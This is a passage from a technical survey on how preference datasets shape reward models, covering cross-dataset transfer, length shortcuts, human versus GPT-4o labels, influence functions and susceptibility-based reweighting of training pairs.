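The maths and code datasets look more like cases of missing coverage. Models trained on Math-Step-DPO and AceCodePair did fairly well on RM-Bench and slightly better than chance on human votes. They had learned little about what people prefer in chat, but nothing systematically wrong there. Only the model trained on the harmlessness part of HH scored below 50% on human votes, at 41.9%, which fits the preference for evasive replies that this data teaches. This is the only clear case in the comparison of a learned preference failing in another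 domain, and the model had no other data to correct it.

Dataset size does not explain these profiles well. Shen and colleagues varied the number of training pairs from four datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section at every size, HH on Reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on Safety. The HH result is odd because the dataset is mainly general conversation. Either the model learns some broadly useful judgement from HH, or a surface cue in the dataset happens to favour the right answers in Reasoning.

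The model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9%, half a point below the model trained on the best single dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding more pairs is not enough to improve a reward model. The result is weak evidence that the extra data did harm, since models trained on the seven mixtures made for the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 language models ranged from 68.1% to 69.4%. The combined data included the two datasets that did worst on their own, Magpie Ultra and the harmlessness part of HH, but they did little visible harm to the average once mixed with the rest.

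### Labels from people and from GPT-4o

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in Chinese with a much larger base model, Qwen2.5 72B. They trained it separately on each of 13 preference datasets and tested it on CheemsBench, a benchmark of Chinese prompts with human judgements. On the part that uses real users' instructions, the model scored 71.9% when trained on MathStackExchange but only 50.2% when trained on MathPreference, although both are maths datasets. Subject matter alone therefore does not determine how well a dataset transfers, though these two may also differ in size and in how their makers collected the labels.

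The same group built a training set, CheemsPreference, from two subsets: about 38,000 comparisons labelled by people and about 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on each subset and then on processed versions of the GPT-4o subset. The first kind of processing balanced length by randomly removing pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. The second used a reward model trained on the human labels to filter out inconsistent GPT-4o labels.

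| Training data | RewardBench (English) | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o labels | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, length balanced | 86.5% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 90.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, both | 91.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Human and processed GPT-4o | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

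Wen and colleagues conclude that neither subset is sufficient alone, because reward models trained on the GPT-4o labels do poorly on CheemsBench and those trained on the human labels do poorly on RewardBench. Before filtering, however, the GPT-4o subset gave worse results than the human subset on both benchmarks, despite being almost nine times as large. It overtook the human subset on RewardBench only after filtering, which relied on the human labels. Part of its final two-point lead may also come from how RewardBench was labelled. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a human-labelled preference dataset, points out that GPT-4 decided the correct response for some prompts in RewardBench's Chat Hard category, and that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

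Length balancing is the most relevant step here because it changes only one known cue. Chosen responses average 458 characters and rejected ones 394 in the GPT-4o subset, compared with 440 and 433 in the human subset. Balancing the GPT-4o pairs raised accuracy on all three tests, even though it left fewer pairs to train on. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on RewardBench, which differs from the training data in both language and tasks, and by 1.2 and 2.5 points on the two parts of CheemsBench. The better responses in CheemsBench are slightly shorter on average, so a preference for length should lower accuracy there.

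These results are consistent with a length shortcut that lowers accuracy beyond the data it was learned from, but they do not establish one, because the removed pairs may have differed in other ways. If GPT-4o overrates long responses, its wrong labels will be concentrated among pairs where the longer response is chosen. Removing some of those pairs would then make the remaining labels more accurate on average and also weaken the length cue. Separate accuracy scores for pairs where the better response is shorter would help distinguish the two effects.

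### Moving between datasets of the same kind

Accuracy can fall sharply even between datasets that are meant to record the same thing. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then relabels more pairs, which are used to train a larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger models directly on the original labels, as ordinary reward models. The table shows the results of this direct training for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on three helpfulness datasets, averaged over three seeds.

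| Trained on | Pairs in training split | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH helpfulness | 115,396 | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 11.7 points lower on HH helpfulness than a model trained on HH itself. A general preference for length is an unlikely cause, because the chosen response is the longer one in most pairs in both datasets (56% in HelpSteer3 and 59% in HH). But the datasets differ in their prompts, writers and labelling rules, and in the average length of chosen responses (389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH). Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

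In one case, training on a different dataset worked better than training on the target data. When the same experiment was run on three harmlessness datasets, the Llama model trained on RAIL, the smallest with 7,862 pairs, scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own 26,874 pairs scored 89.3%. The shorter response is usually the preferred one in both datasets, so this shared cue may have helped, but always choosing the shorter response would score only about 62% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

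Le and colleagues tested models only within helpfulness or within harmlessness. They did not compare across the two, which would be the most useful test of whether a shortcut spreads. The longer response wins in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs but in 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs, so the length cue reverses between them.

Averaged over both kinds of data and two model families in their experiments, training on another dataset's original labels instead of the target's own lowered scores by 5.2 points. Replacing those original labels with a weak model's labels lowered scores by only another 1.2 points under the standard method. The mismatch between datasets therefore had a larger effect than the imperfect labels.

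Le and colleagues suggest that training shifts a model's internal features towards ones specific to the source dataset. To limit this, their method, ANCHOR, penalises the model when its final-layer representation of a response moves away from the one produced by a frozen copy of the original model. With weak labels from HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the Llama model's accuracy on HH helpfulness from 54.4% to 61.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered accuracy on the same test from 59.4% to 56.8%. Neither result shows which features were responsible.

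### Margin and connectivity

A dataset can also transfer badly because its pairs never vary in the ways that matter for the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two reward models of the type being trained, and $m_f$ and $m_g$ their margins on a pair. Connectivity is the lowest value that this ratio can take:

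$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\left[(m_f-m_g)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\left[(m_f-m_g)^2\right]}$$

If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two models can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Training then has little basis for choosing the right one. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that depends on both connectivity and the true margins $m^*$:

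$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\left(|m^*| \geq k\right) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least $k$. Large margins help because a moderate error in the scores will not reverse the ranking. $C$ shrinks with more training data and grows with a more flexible model. In experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

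To test this on real data, they drew 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. For each dataset, they kept the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fixed and trained only a final layer that turns them into a score. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a Skywork-Reward-V2 model had relabelled. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
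|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues read this as support for their theory. They attribute SHP's advantage over the two datasets with more safety content to its higher connectivity, and UltraFeedback's advantage over SHP to its larger margins. But with two explanatory measures and only four datasets, the theory could fit many patterns of results. The connectivity estimates also look rough. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback on its own test pairs is 0.0009, lower than for SHP.

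Even a perfect estimate of connectivity would not reveal shortcuts, because connectivity measures only coverage. Shortcuts depend on which response in each pair is labelled as chosen. The formula squares the difference between margins, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair leaves connectivity unchanged. In the earlier example of maths and chat, if a share $p$ of the training pairs comes from maths, connectivity to the chat pairs is $1-p$, because the maths pairs show no difference in quality. It would still be $1-p$ if the longer response won only half the maths pairs, although the length cue would then gain no weight.

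### Leaving one source out

Removing one source from a mixture shows how that source affects accuracy elsewhere more directly than training on each source alone. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think Twice* with a mixture of HelpSteer3, the Skywork data, Math-Step-DPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. Removing any one of the four lowered the scores, so each source helped overall. A source that helps overall can still teach a shortcut that lowers accuracy elsewhere, for instance if its safety coverage adds more to the score than the shortcut takes away in chat.

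Their reward model also works differently from those discussed so far. It is built on Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. It reads both responses together, picks a few criteria, writes an analysis, and re-examines the responses before choosing one. Training uses reinforcement learning, which penalises a wrong final choice, instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Such a model can still learn shortcuts, but the formulas for how a shared cue gains weight do not directly apply to it.

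That experiment included or excluded the Skywork data as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of Magpie Ultra, whose rejected responses contain the stray formatting marker. Chen and colleagues removed Magpie Ultra but also added other maths and code pairs, and they did not compare the result with a matching model that kept Magpie Ultra. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same reward model with and without this subset. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 results compare complete mixtures, so they do not show the effect of any one component either.

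The closest available evidence is the model that Liu and colleagues trained on Magpie Ultra alone. It averaged 55.5%, the second lowest of all, while three other Magpie datasets reached 66.2% to 67.0%. A shortage of data is an unlikely reason, since the Skywork mixture alone includes more than 22,000 pairs from Magpie Ultra, and Math-Step-DPO reached 60.2% with about 10,000. The marker is a plausible reason, because a model that uses it to tell the responses apart can fit the training pairs without learning much else. That would explain the low accuracy after training on Magpie Ultra alone, but not whether the subset lowers accuracy elsewhere when it is part of a mixture. Training on the full Skywork data twice, once as published and once with the marker and the extra turns cut from the rejected responses, would test this without changing the amount of maths and code.

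### How many results pass the test for spread

A convincing test must use training sets of equal size, specify the cue, and report accuracy separately on pairs where that cue favors the rejected response, but none of these results meets all three conditions.

| Comparison | Equal size | Named cue | Separate score on cue-opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: single datasets | No | No | No, only the RM-Bench average |
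| Liu and colleagues: RLHFlow with and without safety | Nearly | No | No, only the RM-Bench average |
| Wen and colleagues: human and GPT-4o labels | No | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues: length balancing | No, the balanced set is smaller | Length | No |
| Le and colleagues: transfer between datasets | No | No | No |
| Pukdee and colleagues: four datasets | Yes | No | No |
| Jiao and colleagues: one source removed | No | No | No |

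## Tracing reward errors to training pairs with influence functions

Retraining without a subset is the most direct way to measure that subset's effect, but each subset needs its own training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained reward model. For each training pair, it predicts how the loss on a chosen validation set would change if that pair had slightly more weight in training. Summing the predictions over a subset estimates which domains the subset helps and which it harms.

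### The influence of one preference pair

Let $\theta$ be the reward model's weights, $\ell_i$ the Bradley–Terry loss on training pair $i$, and $V$ the average loss on the validation set. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ pairs, with a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on pair $i$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

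At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_i = 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The weights therefore shift by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ per unit of extra weight, and the chain rule converts this into a change in validation loss:

$$I_i = \frac{dV}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla V^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

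*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for reward models. A positive value means that more weight on the pair raises the validation loss, so the pair is harmful, and a negative value means that it is helpful. Some papers use the opposite sign. Removing the pair corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in validation loss is $-I_i/n$.

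The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the pair's loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. $\nabla V$ is the same direction for the validation loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers one loss also tends to lower the other. The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the pair's effect in directions that many other pairs constrain, where one more pair can hardly move the weights, and enlarges it in directions that few pairs constrain.

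For $K$ validation pairs with margins $m_k$, the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$I_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\sigma(m_k))\,(1-\sigma(m_i))\;\nabla m_k^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_i$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ makes the gradient small for pairs that the model already ranks confidently.

### Approximating the Hessian

Nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly for a large model, because the Hessian of a reward model with 8 billion weights has more than $10^{19}$ entries. Researchers usually start by reducing the number of trainable weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter model of Min and colleagues has about 42 million trainable weights, which is still far too many for an exact inverse.

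One way around the problem is to compute the product $H^{-1}\nabla V$ iteratively, without forming $H$. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) does this with the conjugate-gradient method. Min and colleagues use DataInf, which approximates the inverse of an averaged matrix by averaging many simple inverses, and so needs only dot products between gradients. A third method, K-FAC, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. These methods typically also use damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, because a trained network is seldom at a true minimum and its Hessian may have no usable inverse.

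Gradient similarity simplifies this further by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, so a pair's influence is the negative dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. If only the final layer is trainable, this is Razin and colleagues' formula for the effect of one training step, expressed as a change in loss instead of margin. Gradient similarity doesn't account for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each direction in parameter space.

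### A table of subsets against domains

To ask which subset harms which domain, one can compute the influence of every pair in subset $S$ on a validation set from domain $D$ and add the results:

$$T_{S,D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} I_i^{D} = -\nabla V_D^\top H^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i\right)$$

The predicted change in the domain's loss from removing the whole subset is $-T_{S,D}$. Dividing $T_{S,D}$ by the subset's share of the data gives the average influence per pair. This average is the better measure of whether low-information data does the most harm, because a large subset can have a large total even if each pair has little effect.

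The invented maths and chat example shows what such a table can reveal. Half the training pairs are now maths pairs, where only length predicts the label, and half are chat pairs, where quality predicts it. The derivation requires a loss with a minimum, so training also includes a small penalty on large weights, $0.05(a^2+b^2)$. The trained model has a quality weight $a$ of 1.26 and a length weight $b$ of 0.82. The chat validation pairs have a quality gap of 0.4.

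| Training pairs | Influence on maths | On chat, better response longer | On chat, better response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.33 | −0.24 | +0.58 |
| Chat, longer response chosen | −0.14 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Chat, shorter response chosen | +0.34 | +0.07 | −1.09 |

The maths pairs help the reward model on maths and on chat pairs whose better response is longer, but they hurt it on the cue-opposed chat pairs. A single chat column would average these two effects. If the longer response were better in more than about 70% of the chat validation pairs, the maths pairs would look helpful for chat overall. Each domain therefore needs a separate column for its cue-opposed pairs.

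The entries are also relative to the rest of the mixture. Without the penalty on large weights, the gradients of all the training pairs would sum to zero at the minimum, so the total influences in each column would also sum to zero. One subset could then look helpful only if another looked harmful, even if every subset taught the model something useful.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, made a similar comparison for language models trained on worked solutions. They averaged the influence of maths and code examples, grouped by difficulty, on maths and code performance. Hard maths problems helped with both, while easy code problems helped most with code. To check this, they replaced easy maths with hard maths and hard code with easy code, keeping the dataset at 17,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model's score then rose from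 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a maths competition with only 30 problems, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding benchmark. The opposite replacement lowered the coding score to 30.0%. However, they concentrated on examples with a helpful influence, so their averages do not test whether examples from one domain harm performance in the other.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for pretraining data, listing which domains supply the examples with extreme influence scores on four held-out sets. No such table seems to exist for a reward model, although Wang and colleagues apply a related measure, susceptibility, to the Skywork pairs.

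### Detecting length and sycophancy bias

Min and colleagues used influence functions to find biased labels in the helpfulness part of HH. They added a length bias to 15,000 training pairs by marking the longer response as chosen in a fifth of them, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In a separate training set, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic responses (ones that flatter the user or agree too readily). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how sycophantic each response was.

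They then built a validation set to oppose each bias. The Concise set has 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, and the Less Sycophantic set has 171 pairs in which the chosen response is less sycophantic. A training pair that teaches the reward model to favour longer responses should raise the model's loss on the Concise set and so have a positive influence value.

Calculating influence is faster if each pair's gradient is compressed first. The compression shuffles the gradient's 42 million numbers, randomly flips their signs and sums them in 65,536 equal-sized groups. This approximately preserves the dot products that DataInf uses to estimate influence, and shrinks each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Detection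 accuracy hardly changed.

The table gives each detector's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen reversed pair above a randomly chosen unreversed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of its predictions | 0.589 | 0.533 |
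| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also caught more reversed pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did by judging the responses directly, at the same rate of false alarms. But to catch 80% of the length-biased pairs, influence functions would also flag about a third of the others, so only about one in seven flagged pairs would have a reversed label.

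The baselines also omit the obvious rule of flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer. That rule would catch every reversed pair in the length experiment. If the training pairs originally had the same length balance as the validation pairs, the rule's AUC would be about 0.69. Influence does better, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be real labelling errors. Min and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original labels. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, then judged the pairs without seeing those labels. They disagreed with the label in 47 of the 100 Concise pairs that looked most harmful and 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

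### When the validation set carries the cue

The method's results depended largely on the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with pairs whose chosen response was longer, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, because the detector tended to rate the planted errors as helpful. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as with the Concise set, so the detector was probably measuring, in large part, whether a pair made the model favour longer or shorter responses.

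Length therefore also predicts the label in a concise validation set, but in the opposite direction. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs that looked most harmful and retrained the model. When they reversed 9.84% of all labels, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on the Concise set but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on the pairs with a longer chosen response. The drop suggests that some of the gain came from a new preference for short responses.

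The accuracies are hard to interpret. Even the reward model trained on the original labels ranked about 49% of all validation pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model that Le and colleagues trained on the same kind of data reached 72.6%.

A mismatch in subject or style can also weaken detection. The AUC fell to 0.620 when the validation set was 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2. The size of the validation set mattered less, since about 50 well-matched pairs gave nearly the full accuracy. That is encouraging for a table of subsets against domains, which would require building a small set of cue-opposed pairs for each domain. A skewed target would be equally misleading for methods that weight training data towards it, such as the one in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), and could skew the length of the data given more weight.

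### Guiding a labeller

Labellers can also use influence functions to find out which cue they overvalue. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert called Alice labels 432 pairs from HelpSteer2 and a non-expert called Bob labels 8,218. Both score responses by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gives verbosity a weight of −0.33, while Bob gives it a positive weight in all five versions the researchers tried.

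In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed each pair's influence on the loss over a validation set labeled by Alice. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence and trained a linear classifier to predict which half a pair belonged to, using the differences in the four ratings. The classifier's weights then replaced the weights Bob had given those ratings. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%. Repeating the procedure with distance from the validation pairs instead of influence made Bob's labels worse.

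This is a favourable test because Alice and Bob use identical ratings and differ only in how they weigh them. Real labellers may also disagree about whether a response is correct, and changing four weights would not resolve that.

### Removing the pairs that look harmful

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether removing harmful pairs improves a reward model. They used TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between two summaries of the same post. To save computation, they kept only the roughly 8,500 pairs with at least one summary of 24 tokens or fewer, and deleted the posts. Their 1-billion-parameter reward model therefore could not compare either summary with the original post.

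In one experiment, the training pairs were ranked by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, the most harmful ones were removed, and the model was retrained from the original checkpoint. Removing 10% of the pairs produced the largest gain, 1.5 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs.

They also removed the pairs that looked most helpful, to test which method identified them better. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%, so gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs. For harmful pairs, gradient similarity did about as well as random removal, and influence appeared to do better.

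Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves sharply, so that finding them requires the Hessian. Another of their results counts against this. The two methods largely agreed on the worst pairs, though they hardly agreed on the best. If both methods removed mostly the same harmful pairs, the difference in accuracy afterwards may be noise.

### From single pairs to whole subsets

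An influence function estimates the effect of a very small change in one pair's weight, so it can be inaccurate when removing a subset is a large change. In the invented example, the estimate predicts that removing all the maths pairs lowers the loss on cue-opposed chat pairs by 0.29, but retraining without them, with the rest of the training loss unchanged, lowers it by 0.38. The estimate also has the length weight falling from 0.82 to 0.28, but retraining reduces it to zero.

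Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same tendency in real data. They retrained logistic regression models after removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, including groups chosen for their similarity. Influence functions usually underestimated the effects of removal but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. They also constructed cases where this agreement fails, so it depends on the data. Logistic regression also favours influence functions because its regularised loss has a single minimum.

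The agreement can break down in neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of similar examples, which is what the subsets of a preference dataset often are. The rank correlation was strong for some combinations of model and dataset and close to zero for others. They improved it in every case by adding a term for each pair of examples in the group:

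$$\Delta V \approx -T_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} u_i^\top H_V\,u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in validation loss from removing the group, $T_S$ is the group's total influence as defined for the table, and $H_V$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The extra terms are large when two examples move the weights in ways that affect the validation loss similarly. The correction does not fix every error. In the invented example, the error comes from how far the weights move, and the correction changes the predicted fall in loss from 0.29 to 0.26, further from the true 0.38. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) presents a correction for the movement of the weights, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in neural networks.

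Ignoring overlap between examples can make influence-based selection worse than random selection. When Heo and colleagues chose 5% of a pool of instruction-tuning data by ordinary influence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. When they added a term that accounts for overlap, the model averaged 66.9.

A strong shortcut is especially hard to trace when thousands of pairs share it. If a reward model has learned to penalise the stray marker in Magpie Ultra heavily, it already ranks the affected pairs confidently, so each pair's gradient is tiny even though the pairs together taught the shortcut. An exact inverse Hessian would largely correct for the small gradients, because the training loss is also nearly flat in their direction. Gradient similarity doesn't include this correction, and strong damping can remove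 it, so either could miss the marker.

### How well influence finds the responsible examples

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions on cases where the cause was known. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern, and kept the test items that a model got right only when it had seen those sentences. They then measured what share of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. With the largest training set, the best method reached 86% for one pattern but only 30% for another, and at most 35% for facts. Many of the remaining sentences were related to the pattern without containing it. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, and K-FAC the most consistent.

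Sindlinger and colleagues note that a high score can come from some other feature that the training example shares with the test item. The same could happen with preference pairs. A maths pair might have a harmful influence on chat because of its length, its formatting or the model that wrote it, and the score would not show which. Removing one cue from the pair and recomputing the influence would help to separate these causes.

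Influence scores are also specific to one model at one point in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the same preference pair can help one language model and harm another under DPO. They also split 5,000 pairs into thirds by gradient similarity and continued training on each third. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement on new pairs, while the third that looked most helpful eventually led to overfitting. Scores computed for a small reward model may therefore not hold for a larger one, or even for the same model after more training.

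## Measuring and reweighting Skywork pairs by susceptibility

Wang and colleagues have come closest to measuring how each subset of a preference dataset affects a reward model in each domain. They trained Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data, estimated how each of the 74,508 pairs affects the model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, and published the averages for two subsets. They then used the estimates to reweight every pair and retrained the model, which partly tests whether the estimates are right.

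### Susceptibility as a covariance

Susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for small language models, uses many sets of weights close to the trained ones, whereas an influence function uses gradients at a single set. If we make many small random changes to a trained reward model, each of which leaves its training loss low, some of the resulting models will have an unusually low loss on a particular training pair. If the same models also tend to have a low loss on the hard maths comparisons, then giving that pair more weight should lower the hard maths loss.

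The susceptibility of benchmark loss $\phi_i$ to training pair $j$ is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\right]$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is over the sampled models. A negative value means that more weight on the pair lowers the benchmark loss. The formula subtracts $L$ because extra weight on one pair leaves less for the others. Each value therefore compares a pair with the average pair, and the values average zero over the training data, as Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning*.

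Wang and colleagues got the sampled models by continuing training, adding random noise at each step and pulling the weights back towards their trained values. They took 400 samples, which used about 2,000 GPU-hours. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimates of this kind approach the true values as the dataset grows, but there is little theory to show that this sampling procedure draws from the right distribution.

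*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents essentially the same covariance as a way to estimate influence without inverting the Hessian. If the training loss is roughly quadratic near the trained weights, the two approaches agree closely:

$$\chi_{ij} \approx -\nabla\phi_i^\top\,(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

The constant $n\beta$ sets how strongly the training loss confines the samples, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. Wang and colleagues set them to 300 and 50,000, which corresponds to an influence function with damping of about 167. This damping is strong unless the loss curves very sharply, so the result should be close to gradient similarity in most directions. The method may therefore also underrate a shortcut that thousands of confidently ranked pairs share, such as the stray marker in Magpie Ultra.

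### From the matrix to a weight for each pair

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row for each benchmark loss and one column for each training pair. In the main experiment there are three rows, for RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. Patterning, the method that Wang and Murfet proposed, starts from a desired change in these losses, $d\mu$, and works backwards to the weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu$$

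Here $\rho_j$ is the new weight of pair $j$, $\chi_j$ is its column of the matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If effects added up linearly, these weights would move the losses a given amount in the desired direction with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. The term $(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the rows, since a pair that affects the Hard loss usually affects the others too. Wang and Murfet had tested the method only on very small models. In one test, reweighting examples of bracket sequences changed which of two equally accurate rules the models learned.

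In the invented maths and chat example, suppose the only aim is to lower the loss on chat pairs whose better response is shorter. Subtracting the average from the influences given earlier leaves +0.54 for the maths pairs, +0.07 for chat pairs with a longer chosen response and −1.14 for chat pairs with a shorter one. Subtracting half of each value from a starting weight of 1 gives weights of 0.73, 0.97 and 1.57. Retraining with these weights reduces the model's weight on length from 0.82 to 0.53 and raises its weight on quality from 1.26 to 1.43. The margin on a cue-opposed chat pair with a quality gap of 0.4 rises from −0.32 to +0.05, so the model now ranks the pair correctly.

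When the formula gives a pair a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. They call this a heuristic, because a swapped pair has a much stronger effect than a true negative weight when the model already ranks the pair confidently. The effect is $e^m$ times as strong at a margin of $m$, or about 20 times at a margin of 3.

Wang and colleagues' main target is (2, −1, −2), which raises the Easy loss and lowers the Normal and Hard losses. They raise the Easy loss because a model that favours length gets some Easy pairs right for the wrong reason. The target changes are about as large as the losses themselves, far beyond the range where a linear approximation is reliable. They therefore use the formula only for the direction of the change, and they chose the target and its strength by trial.

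### What OffsetBias and Magpie Ultra do in each domain

The table gives average susceptibilities in thousandths. It divides RM-Bench's safety prompts into harmful ones, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that look alarming, which it should answer.

| Benchmark loss | All Skywork pairs | Magpie Ultra | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Easy | −0.1 | −12.2 | +25.5 |
| Chat, Normal | −8.4 | −4.4 | −15.3 |
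| Chat, Hard | −27.2 | −5.1 | −74.3 |
| Code, Easy | −8.0 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Code, Normal | −9.1 | −7.5 | −10.4 |
| Code, Hard | −11.4 | −5.7 | −19.3 |
| Maths, Easy | −14.3 | −18.7 | +2.9 |
| Maths, Normal | −8.1 | −6.6 | −9.5 |
| Maths, Hard | −6.3 | +3.5 | −29.3 |
| Should refuse, Easy | −11.0 | −18.7 | +0.5 |
| Should refuse, Normal | −17.6 | −9.1 | −35.9 |
| Should refuse, Hard | −26.3 | −0.1 | −76.3 |
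| Should answer, Easy | +13.2 | −5.0 | +48.6 |
| Should answer, Normal | +2.3 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Should answer, Hard | −9.9 | +1.4 | −22.0 |

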